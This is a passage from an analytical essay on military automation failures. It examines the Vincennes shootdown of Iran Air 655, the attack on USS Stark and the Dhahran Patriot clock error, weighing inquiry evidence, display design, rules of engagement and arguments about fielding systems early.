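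The Vincennes carried Aegis, which combines a long-range radar with computers that follow several hundred tracks at once, display them to the crew and control the ship's missiles. Aegis also records its data and many of the buttons that operators press, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, could compare the recordings with the crew's testimony. His comparison is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), to which two of his superiors added their opinions.

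### From takeoff to launch

At 10:13 a.m. Iranian time, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on a group of Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The cruiser's radar picked up the plane almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and climbing, on a course toward the two ships. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas the week before, and American commanders expected some kind of attack over the 4 July weekend.

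The identification supervisor, who classified new aircraft, challenged the airliner by IFF, which has several modes. Mode II is for military aircraft, while military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III. The supervisor read the replies on a separate display that accepted signals only from a distance he set by hand. Fogarty reconstructed what probably went wrong:

1. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, and the display began accepting replies from that distance.
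2. He left the setting alone for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew on, but the display went on picking up replies from around the airfield.
3. The weather that morning trapped radio signals near the surface of the sea and carried them much farther than usual, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could answer the ship.
4. The display showed Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 to the whole team.

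The supervisor had also checked the airline schedule but missed Flight 655, which was listed for that morning. In *The Fog of War*, Navy historian Cox (2018) attributes this to the dark room, confusion over time zones and the flight's late departure.

At 10:20 one of the ship's two main guns jammed. To aim the other, the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots, and books and loose equipment fell from the consoles. A minute later the crew told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an F-14 was approaching and that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. Around this time an officer said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

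Rogers held his fire at 20 miles. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who passed data to the senior officers, began calling out that it was losing altitude. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner eight miles away, at 13,500 feet.

Humans decided to fire, and Aegis did not choose or engage the target by itself. The tapes show the ship's air-warfare coordinator struggling with the manual steps before launch, pressing the wrong buttons several times while his console kept prompting him to select a weapon. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, so ARI's five-second rule would not have saved the airliner.

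### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Crew's reports and recollections | Aegis tapes |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Mode II, code 1100, as used by Iranian F-14s | Only Mode III, code 6760, throughout the flight |
| Altitude | Falling, to between 6,000 and 10,000 feet at launch | Climbing, from 7,000 feet at 29 miles to 12,950 feet at launch |
| Speed | Rising, to about 445 knots | About 385 knots at launch |
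| Path | Unlike an airliner's, and turning to attack | Inside the airway, about 3.4 miles from its centerline |

The tapes match both separate intelligence and what the frigate USS Sides observed. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on his computers, he "might not have engaged".

Some of the figures the crew remembered may date from after the missiles hit the airliner. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, which was the altitude of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after impact. But faulty memory can't explain the whole discrepancy, because crew members were calling out a descent before Rogers fired.

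Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome. He also argued that the F-14 label made little difference, since the crew would otherwise have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and acted much the same way. If Crowe is right, a crew with perfect displays might still have shot down the airliner, and the fault lay more in the rules for judging an unknown aircraft than in Aegis.

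### Evidence that fitted an airliner too

Rogers gave a long list of reasons for thinking the aircraft hostile. Several of them would have been just as true of an airliner.

The aircraft did not answer repeated warnings. Cox counts ten, seven of them on the military distress frequency. The task force's briefing had told arriving crews that on this frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". The other three went out on the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it because he was busy with the climb and two sets of air traffic controllers. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Nobody tried the controllers' frequencies. American ships in the Gulf had only one radio each for the civilian band, and retuning it could take an hour.

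Rogers had also ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft, which would normally alert a fighter pilot, but the aircraft didn't react. Airliners don't normally carry the receiver that detects such a radar, so the lack of a reaction was, if anything, slight evidence that the aircraft was an airliner. The absence of signals from a fighter's own radar was also slight evidence of this, though an F-14 can fly with its radar off.

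The task force's orders made it difficult for any pilot to prove that an aircraft was harmless. The orders described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment, so a civilian IFF code and a position inside an airway did little to show that an aircraft was harmless. They also classed every track coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to connect Flight 655 with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came". It is hard to see what proof the pilot could have supplied without hearing the warnings. Crist ordered that the rule about tracks from Iran be corrected.

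Even a real F-14 would probably not have been attacking. In the month before the shootdown, American ships challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft. The Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping had been in February. The Navy had no record of Iranian F-14s bombing ships, though it thought Iran might have modified them to do so. But Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a sea battle with the Americans in April, and Rogers was now fighting another sea battle.

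The attack on Stark killed 37 sailors. If Rogers expected a similar loss aboard Vincennes, and a mistake would kill 290 people in an airliner, then under the firing rule for uncertain tracks he should have fired only if the probability of an attack was above 290/(290 + 37), or 89 percent. If he feared losing 290 of his own crew, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Rogers did not know how many people were in the aircraft, and a captain may put his own crew first. But with a possible airliner on the screen, he needed strong evidence, and much of what he had was weak.

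### Stress or a reused track number

Fogarty could not explain why the crew saw a descent, so he asked a Navy medical team for help. Drawing on its advice, he suggested that stress had distorted the crew's perceptions. The team called this "scenario fulfillment", fitting new data to an event one already expects. The tactical information coordinator had heard that the aircraft was an F-14 and may have unconsciously made the numbers fit an attack.

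Fogarty also offered the simpler possibility that the coordinator called out only the range, or confused the range and altitude on his console. The range to an approaching aircraft keeps falling, so anyone who mistook those numbers for altitude would have thought the aircraft was descending.

Rogers has never accepted the stress explanation. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) quotes a medical report that Rogers published in his memoir. The report found it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all misperceive their displays in the same way. Roberts treats the team that wrote it as the one that advised Fogarty, but she dates the team's visit to August, after Fogarty had signed his own report, so there may have been two teams.

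The objection is strong only if the five people reached their conclusions separately. They were listening to the same crowded voice channel, and by the end the coordinator was reportedly shouting. Three others shared his belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached it independently. Like the Patriot operators near Karbala, the officers aboard Vincennes may have treated one repeated error as several independent confirmations.

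Captain Rogers's explanation is that the airliner was confused with a second aircraft. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. Sides then reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, and the Vincennes computers adopted that number. At 10:21 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link, and its messages used 4474 for a US Navy jet more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474, and someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the Navy jet, which was descending toward an aircraft carrier.

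Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain, tested this explanation in her 1992 master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. She compared the tape data statistically with the crew's recollections and found support for a mix-up between the two aircraft. She concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. Roberts, her adviser, is more cautious and writes that we may never know. Dotterway relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the result.

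Fogarty's own timeline contains evidence for the mix-up. During the minute after 10:22, someone at a console selected track 4474, the jet, for five seconds. The tapes recorded the jet's speed at that moment as 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but after the shootdown the crew reported the airliner's speed as 445. Confusing it with the jet would explain the error.

The reused track number explains the last half minute less well. The computers dropped track 4474 no later than 10:23:45, about 40 seconds after the operator selected it. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until about then. The coordinator's false reports came later, when the old number no longer referred to a descending jet. The reused number could have first suggested a fast, descending aircraft, and the coordinator could then have misread or misheard later numbers as confirming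 it. The two explanations are compatible, though neither Fogarty nor Dotterway combines them in this way.

Fogarty found that no two aircraft had carried track number 4131 at the same time. This does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which depends on two aircraft carrying number 4474 one after the other. Roberts reports that the inquiry team received a briefing on the number change, but she found no sign that it used the briefing in the report.

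People soon treated the stress explanation as more certain than the evidence justified. In October 1988, five psychologists told Congress that stress had clearly contributed to the shootdown. They based this on their reading of Fogarty's report, which had only suggested it. Congress then funded a research program on decisions under stress, and the program's researchers cited the Vincennes as an example.

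### The captain's choices

Rogers was under pressure partly because of decisions made earlier that morning, and accounts differ on who made them. Fogarty writes that a superior sent Vincennes north to investigate the gunboats. Cox writes that Rogers moved the ship 50 miles off its air-defense station on his own initiative, was told to go back, and turned north again at full speed when his helicopter reported gunfire. Both say Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight. According to Cox, Less did not know this when he gave permission to shoot at the gunboats, which had probably fired only a short warning burst.

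Other officers already called the ship "robo-cruiser", partly for its technology and partly for the aggressive way Rogers handled it. Some of them thought he had created the emergency himself. If they were right, much of the cause of the shootdown was his conduct rather than automation, because a captain with an ordinary radar could also have chased the gunboats into the airliner's path.

For the Gulf, Rogers had also moved air-defense decisions from the ship's air-warfare coordinator to a more senior officer, who became his main adviser on air threats. The adviser also had to talk to the task force by radio about both the air and the surface fight. A less experienced officer, who had not finished qualifying for the job, took over as coordinator. Crist concluded that the change removed a second check on reports about aircraft. The adviser accepted that the airliner was descending and told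 Rogers so as a fact, although his console showed it climbing. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on the adviser.

Rogers did show restraint. He had permission to fire at 20 miles, but he let the aircraft come several miles closer, at some risk to his ship if the aircraft had been hostile.

### What USS Sides concluded

Sides, a frigate without Aegis, was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, had heard Vincennes call the plane an F-14. His crew pointed a missile radar at it and got no reaction. They detected no fighter radar, and their own radar showed a steady climb. Cox writes that Carlson concluded it was an airliner.

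Fogarty's report gives a more limited account, in which an officer aboard Sides judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, partly because of past experience and partly because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. That reasoning would have held even if the aircraft had been a fighter. Two other men aboard Sides identified it as a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for the regular service to Dubai. One of them remembered reporting this to the ship's tactical officer, who did not remember hearing it.

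The crew of the USS Sides had an easier problem, because the aircraft was not flying straight at them and their ship was not turning hard in a gunfight. But they had also heard the false F-14 report and kept checking it against their radar, which shows the mistake was avoidable with equipment much less advanced than Aegis.

Carlson did not pass on his conclusion because he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had a more accurate picture of the situation. The radar was better, but the crew misinterpreted the information it gave them. This is a form of automation bias that critics of military AI rarely discuss, in which people outside an advanced system have the correct answer but keep quiet because of the system's reputation.

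### "Functioned as designed"

Fogarty found that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that no equipment fault had contributed to the shootdown. He found nobody negligent. Crowe agreed and pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. He held Iran mainly responsible, saying it had started the sea fight and let an airliner fly into it. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew a letter of censure already issued to one officer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

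Human-factors specialists, who study how people use equipment, object to dividing the blame this way. The psychologists who testified to Congress said that complex technology had made predictable errors of judgment worse. Designers can often prevent errors they can predict, so a design that makes misreading likely is part of the failure.

The layout of the displays supports them. Four large screens in front of the senior officers showed each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but could not show its current altitude, which appeared as a number on small readouts at the consoles. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read the number, remember it and read it again. At 10:20 an operator attached the label "F-14" to the airliner on the large screen. From then on, the senior officers could see the false identification at a glance but had to look elsewhere for evidence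 against it. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

The IFF display had a similar flaw. An operator could reasonably expect the display to follow an aircraft he had selected, but he had to keep adjusting the distance by hand. The main computers matched each IFF reply to the right track automatically and never recorded Mode II from the airliner. The automated matching was correct, and the error came from a step the designers had left to the operator.

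The inquiry's recommendations support much of the critics' case because they suggest that the equipment played a part. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF display follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and called for more "human engineering" of the displays.

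The design does not excuse everyone involved, since the adviser needed only to look at the console in front of him, and the crew of Sides read their altitudes correctly. But people under fire will sometimes fail to look, and a warship's combat system should allow for that. Saying that Aegis "functioned as designed" means only that it met its specification, which may not have suited a crew fighting near a civilian airport.

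### Whether the Navy sent Aegis too soon

The first Aegis cruiser entered service in 1983, five years before the shootdown. Fogarty examined the condition of the equipment and the crew's training but did not review the operational tests that Aegis went through before the Navy fielded it, so his report gives no grounds for saying that the Navy fielded it too early. The report is more useful for judging whether Vincennes was ready for the Gulf.

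The Navy ordered the Vincennes to the Persian Gulf at short notice on 20 April 1988, and the ship left California five days later. It skipped two exercises that ships normally completed before joining the force there. The Navy nonetheless gave it the highest readiness ratings, and the crew successfully fired two missiles in the Philippines in May.

The crew also practiced against 17 attacking aircraft amid other air traffic. This was the closest they came to the problem they faced in July, but they told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, the encrypted IFF that only friendly military aircraft can answer. Neither an Iranian fighter nor an Iranian airliner would reply to it, so the exercise gave the crew little practice in telling the two apart. Fogarty recommended that future missile exercises include drones flying like airliners.

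The equipment was also poorly suited to the Gulf, as Patriot's automatic mode was to Iraq. Fogarty wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and Bandar Abbas was only minutes away by air.

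The Navy's top officer, Admiral Carlisle Trost, objected to sending an Aegis cruiser into these confined waters, but the defense secretary overruled him. Crowe defended the decision because of Iran's Silkworm missiles, which could reach a ship from the shore within seconds of launch. Iran had already fired ten of them at Kuwait and was building more launch sites near the strait. Aegis was the best defense the Navy had. The argument for fielding weapons fast is most persuasive in a case like this, where the threat was real and the alternative was to send a less capable ship.

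The term "premature fielding" therefore applies to using Aegis to tell civilian from military aircraft at short range during a fight. It does not clearly apply to the system as a whole, and it applies least to the defense against Silkworm missiles.

### What the shootdown cost the United States

The United States apologized and offered compensation to the victims' families. Iran accused it of shooting down the airliner deliberately and sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead. Soon after the shootdown, Crowe had told reporters that Vincennes was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. According to Cox, Iranians still regard the shootdown as a deliberate war crime.

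Some people argue that the disaster helped the United States by hastening the end of the war. Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution about two weeks later, and in this view its leaders had concluded that the United States was about to fight openly on Iraq's side. The timing fits, but it is difficult to tell how much the shootdown mattered because Iran had other reasons to stop. Iraq had been winning on land before 3 July, and Fogarty's report mentions its recent victories as a reason to expect Iranian retaliation at sea.

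Even if the shootdown did hasten the ceasefire, it would not count in favor of Aegis, because Iran's leaders would have been reacting to a mistake that they thought was a deliberate attack.

The Navy changed its training and displays after the shootdown, but it did not lose confidence in Aegis the way the Air Force later lost confidence in Patriot. It kept using the ships, and Crowe recommended keeping an Aegis cruiser in the region for as long as Silkworm missiles remained a threat. Part of the reason may be that an institution can more easily keep using a system when its failures harm outsiders. The dead on Flight 655 were foreign civilians, whereas Patriot killed allied aircrew and an American pilot.

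### Vincennes and the three test questions

Most parts of the failure were visible beforehand, but nobody had tested them together. The designers must have known that the IFF display did not follow its target, and anyone who used the large screens could see that they lacked altitude. The operators knew less than they needed to, and Fogarty asked the Navy to make sure that they understood the IFF display's settings. It is less clear whether anyone foresaw the problem with reused track numbers. Vincennes had spent 30 May practicing data exchange with an AWACS radar plane, so the Navy knew that shared tracks needed attention, but the crew had no rehearsed way to notice when a track number was reassigned to another aircraft during a fight.

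Whether the harm from the failure outweighed the benefits of Aegis depends on what counts as an advantage. The Navy lost no ships or aircraft and kept its best defense against Silkworm missiles. Vincennes never faced a Silkworm attack, so the value of that defense aboard the ship lay in deterrence and readiness, which are hard to measure. In military terms alone, the incident gives the erosion claim little support. It gives more if advantage includes political standing, since the United States had come to the Gulf to protect neutral traffic and then killed 290 people on a scheduled flight. That harm was serious and lasting, but it was not the loss of combat power that the erosion claim usually predicts.

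Holding the cruiser back would have left other ships with a weaker defense against the Silkworms, and the exercises that Vincennes missed would have helped only if they had included aircraft flying like airliners. Smaller measures would have helped more and caused little delay. The Navy could have given the ship a second civilian-band radio, converted the airline schedule to the ship's time zone, and required the air-defense adviser to check the altitude himself before he recommended firing. Rogers could also have left the gunboats alone once they were in Iranian waters, which would have required no change to Aegis.

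## Attacks that got through: USS Stark in 1987 and Dhahran in 1991

The Patriot crews of 2003 and the captain of the Vincennes fired at aircraft they should have left alone. In two other cases from the same region, an American defense failed to fire and 65 Americans died. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot hit the frigate USS Stark, and the ship's automatic gun did not fire. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud because the battery's clock had drifted. The corrected software was still on its way.

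### Eleven minutes aboard Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, Stark was patrolling international waters about 20 nautical miles outside the war zone that Iran had declared. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 missions over the Gulf to attack shipping in nine months and had hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. The United States was protecting countries that supported Iraq's war effort, and American radar operators did not list the Iraqi flights as hostile.

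Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal inquiry, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released his findings with most of the opinions blacked out. About an hour before the attack, an AWACS radar plane was tracking an Iraqi Mirage fighter, and the destroyer USS Coontz relayed the fighter's position every few minutes. At 8:15 p.m. Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, who was running the combat information center, to watch the Mirage closely.

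| Time (p.m.) | Events aboard Stark |
|---|---|
| 8:50 | The sailor who operates the Phalanx gun leaves for the toilet. He is still away when the missiles hit. |
| 8:58 | Stark's radar detects the Mirage 70 nautical miles away. Brindel has just gone to his cabin, and nobody tells him. |
| 9:02 | Moncrief learns that the plane will pass within four miles. Its radar briefly locks on to the ship. |
| 9:03 | An operator asks to send a radio warning. Moncrief answers, "No, wait." |
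| 9:05 | The Mirage turns toward the ship, 32.5 miles away. Nobody notices. |
| 9:07 | The pilot fires an Exocet missile from about 22 miles. A lookout sees a light and takes it for something on the water. |
| 9:08 | The pilot fires a second Exocet. Stark sends its first two radio warnings. |
| 9:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart. |

The first missile did not explode, but each missile carried about 300 pounds of propellant into the crew's sleeping quarters, where it burned. The attack killed 37 sailors. The National Interest's *USS Stark* describes the attacker as a business jet, but Sharp identified it as a Mirage. His team had to ask outside experts whether a Mirage could carry two Exocets. The type of aircraft makes little difference to how the crew handled it.

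Staff of the House Armed Services Committee ran a separate inquiry but interviewed only enlisted sailors. The officers under investigation had followed their lawyers' advice and refused to speak to the staff. The Naval Institute therefore gives more weight to the inquiry by Sharp, who questioned everyone involved. The committee's chairman, Les Aspin, blamed "errors of omission" by the ship's crew and the Iraqi pilot, according to Stars and Stripes' *Panel says errors caused Stark incident* (1987).

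### A gun on stand-by

Phalanx is a radar-controlled gun that fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within about a mile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. An Exocet flies at just under the speed of sound and covers that mile in about five seconds. A crew that waits to authorize each shot will usually be too late, so the gun is most useful in automatic mode.

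Sharp found that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack, so it could not fire until someone changed the setting. Brindel told reporters that he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that he would have been derelict to do otherwise, because so many friendly aircraft flew in the region.

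The ship's other defenses were not ready either. The crew armed the chaff launchers less than a minute before the first hit and never fired them. Nobody locked a fire-control radar on to the Mirage until the last minute. The executive officer, the second in command, had come in on routine business and was sitting at the weapons console, so the officer who needed it could not start until he got up. Brindel thought the ship was at a higher state of readiness than the officers on watch did.

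Two automated systems besides the gun were out of use. The automatic tracker for the air-search radar had broken down, so a sailor tracked the Mirage by hand, which may help explain why nobody noticed the turn. The Naval Institute also reports that the operator of the equipment that detects enemy radar had switched off its audible missile alarm. He later said the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from his other work.

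The attack on the Stark is an argument for leaving automation switched on, but it also supports the erosion claim, because the crew bypassed their equipment, as Kane and Chaudhry predict. The operator silenced an alarm that gave too many false warnings, and the captain avoided an automatic mode that could not reliably tell a missile from a friendly aircraft. Both men had sensible reasons, but because of these defects the crew went without protection that the Navy had bought and installed.

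Brindel's reason is less convincing for the few minutes of the Mirage's approach than for a general policy. Phalanx reaches only about a mile, and the crew expected the Mirage to pass four miles away, so switching to automatic then would probably have put little friendly traffic at risk.

### Whether automatic mode would have stopped the missiles

Setting Phalanx to automatic would probably not have been enough to stop the missiles unless Stark had also changed course. The ship was steering 300 degrees and the missiles came from 270, so they approached 30 degrees to the left of the bow. Phalanx could not fire through the ship itself, and the Naval Institute places that direction near the edge of the area the gun could cover. The missiles may have flown in along the blind zone. Brindel's officers never turned the ship, although about four minutes passed between the Mirage's turn and the first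 hit, which was probably long enough. The Naval Institute judges that Phalanx "might have" stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and also turned broadside.

A badly connected wire had also made the gun intermittently fail one of its operating tests, and the fault was still there when Stark left port. The crew had not fired or calibrated the gun since 22 March, and the calibration was overdue. Some of them wrongly believed they could practice firing it only in approved gunnery areas. Brindel did not report the fault because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would still work in an emergency setting and that a replacement part was on order.

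Unnamed officials told the Los Angeles Times that there was no evidence the gun would have been unable to fire if the crew had had time to switch it to automatic. They also said it should have alerted the crew even in manual, which it did not do (*Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*). The Naval Institute writes that the gun still searches for targets in stand-by and that nothing indicates this one detected the missiles. If so, it might have missed them in automatic too. But if stand-by had stopped the search, the lack of an alert is not evidence of how the gun would have performed.

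Three days before the attack, the Navy tested an Aegis cruiser and a sister ship of Stark against simulated Exocets off Puerto Rico. The Naval Institute reports that the Navy rated the defenses only "adequate" and that the ships' sensors sometimes lost track of the incoming missile.

The two inquiries reached compatible conclusions about whether the crew could have prevented the hit. Sharp concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship without its taking the first hit, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987) concluded that nothing the crew did could have ruled out a hit, though they could have made one less likely, as quoted in Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012). Sharp was describing what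 the whole system could do, which is consistent with the House staff's view that success was not certain. Neither Sharp nor the House staff claimed that Phalanx alone would have saved the ship.

USS Coontz is a better comparison. On 14 May an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of the ship, and the crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for his answer, they turned the ship broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned toward them. The crew did all this by hand, and none of it could have brought down a friendly aircraft by mistake. Crews deciding whether to fire have to weigh the risk of hitting the wrong target against the risk of failing to stop an attack, but they can prepare to fire without making that trade-off.

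Moncrief's calm also had some statistical support. Under the rule for firing on uncertain tracks, and counting only the pilot's life against the 37 sailors, he should have shot at the Mirage only if the chance of an attack was above 1 in 38. Iraqi pilots had flown 330 missions without attacking an American warship, so an attack flight alone did not justify shooting. It was much rarer for a plane to lock its radar on to the ship and then turn toward it, and the crew should have taken the easy precautions long before that point.

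### From Stark to the Vincennes

Stark's crew already had permission to defend themselves. Their rules of engagement made the captain responsible for taking all possible measures to protect his ship, and they included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

In practice, commanders had stressed restraint. Brindel said in July 1988 that an American warship had nearly shot down an Iranian 747 full of pilgrims, in 1985 as he remembered it, and that senior officials afterwards repeatedly told every captain in the Gulf to be cautious. Time's reporter could not immediately confirm this with the Navy, and Brindel had an obvious interest in explaining why he had held back. But the Naval Institute agrees that the initial briefings may have discouraged an early response.

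After the attack, the military revised the rules. Admiral Crowe wrote in the U.S. Department of Defense report on the Vincennes that the new version "clarified" captains' authority to act on signs of hostile intent and made their duty to protect their crews unambiguous. The revision therefore changed the emphasis more than it changed captains' legal authority. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a warning to all countries whose aircraft used the Gulf. Pilots had to be ready to identify themselves on specified radio channels, and those who did not answer, or who flew threateningly, risked being fired on. This increased the danger to airliners whose pilots were not listening to those channels.

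Captains in the Gulf could also see that holding fire had ended Brindel's and Moncrief's careers. The Navy relieved both men and the executive officer of duty within five weeks. In his report, Sharp accused Brindel of "laxness", and the Navy let Brindel and Moncrief resign without courts-martial.

It is therefore plausible that the attack on Stark made the Vincennes shootdown more likely. Captain Rogers feared losing his own ship, and the attack on Stark was reason enough for that fear. Brindel thought it had probably influenced Rogers, although he was guessing at Rogers's reasoning. Crowe, describing the background to Rogers's decision, mentioned mines and then listed attacks on American forces, putting "the STARK tragedy" first, before the battle of April 1988.

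But the revised rules had been in force for many months by July 1988, and American ships had routinely challenged aircraft without destroying an airliner. The crew of USS Sides, in the same waters and with the same history, judged Flight 655 no threat. The false reports that the airliner was an F-14 and was descending came from displays, track numbers and communication habits that had nothing to do with Stark. Stark probably made captains willing to fire on less evidence, and the false reports then made the evidence look stronger than it was. The available sources are not enough to estimate how much each contributed.

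If Brindel was right about the 747, the Navy discouraged captains from firing after a near-miss with an airliner, then encouraged them to fire after 37 deaths. These changes moved the threshold for firing without making it easier to tell an airliner from an attacker. Showing altitude on the large screens or adding a second civilian-band radio would have helped more.

### The Patriot's clock

At Dhahran the crew had kept their system running for too long. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains the failure.

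When a Patriot's radar first detects an object that might be a Scud, the software predicts where the object will appear next. It then searches only the range gate, a small window around that point. The battery can fire once the software finds the object there and confirms it as a Scud, but if the window is in the wrong place, the software finds nothing and the battery does not fire.

The computer made the prediction from the target's speed and the time. It counted the time since it was last switched on as a whole number of tenths of a second, then converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers truncated it. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds in each tenth. After *h* hours, or 36,000*h* tenths, the clock was off by about 0.00343*h* seconds.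 The window shifted by that error multiplied by the target's speed.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) | Shift as a share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The first three columns are GAO's. In the last column, Israeli crews measured the 20 percent figure, and the other values are scaled from it in proportion. These percentages imply a window about 275 meters across. The target should be at the window's center, so a shift of half the width puts the target outside, and Army officials confirmed that a Patriot could not track a Scud beyond that point. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its window had shifted by five times that limit.

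GAO's distances are based on a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters a second, a fifth faster than the 3,750 miles per hour GAO gives elsewhere. At the lower speed, the shift would have been about 575 meters, still far too much.

GAO's explanation also leaves out a step. The prediction depends on the very short time between the last radar detection and the present. If the computer had taken both times from the same faulty conversion, nearly all of the error would have canceled out. The error could have caused the failure only if some part of the software compared a faulty time with a more accurate one, and GAO does not identify where. But the Army's analysis and GAO's own check of the program both traced the failure to the time conversion.

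On 25 February 1991 the Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to track an incoming Scud, and nobody fired at it. The missile hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. It also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

### Ten days in transit

The corrected software did arrive the next day. GAO gives the dates:

- On 11 February the Patriot office in Huntsville, Alabama, received the Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours.
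- On 16 February it released software that corrected the error.
- On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the window, without saying how long was too long.
- On 25 February the Scud hit the barracks.
- On 26 February the software reached Dhahran.

The engineers wrote the correction in five days, and delivery took another ten because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. Crews did not need to wait for it, because they could set the clock back to zero by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Doing this every eight hours would have kept the target well inside the window, and a crew would have lost only about 0.3 percent of its operating time.

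Nobody told American crews to restart their Patriot systems. Army officials assumed that the crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch, and they did not use the Israeli data to work out when the system would fail. The data showed a 20 percent shift in the radar's range gate after eight hours, and simple arithmetic extends that to 50 percent, the point of failure, after twenty.

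Critics of speed-first adoption can fairly use this case. Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one position. The Army sent it to defend fixed sites against missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. The Army did not run an endurance test to look for other problems of this kind until after the war. Leaving a battery on for one day before the deployment and measuring the window would have exposed the fault.

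Dhahran supports the argument for fielding quickly just as well. The Army had never used Patriot against Scuds before the war, and much of what it learned about them came from using the system in combat. It changed the software six times during the conflict. The Israelis found the clock error because they attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders also had recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Israelis were doing what Hegseth calls "continuous field experimentation", with feedback in days, which the American crews lacked.

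But quickly repairing a system already in use differs from quickly fielding a new one. Waiving a test would not have brought the software to Dhahran any sooner, because from 16 February the delay was in transporting it by aircraft and truck. A clear message on 11 February would have been faster than repairing the system or fielding a new one.

An earlier fix would only have given the battery a chance to shoot, so the number of lives it would have saved is also uncertain. If all 28 deaths depended on the intercept, the expected number saved is about 27 at the success rate the Army first claimed for Patriot in that war, and about 3 at the auditors' rate of 9 percent. The estimate of 3 may be too low, because an intercept can succeed without leaving strong evidence.

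### Counting both kinds of death

Critics of military AI usually cite the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns, which were errors of commission. The four cases together look different.

| Case | Error | American and allied dead | Other dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Omission | 37 | 0 |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Commission | 0 | 290 |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Omission | 28 | 0 |
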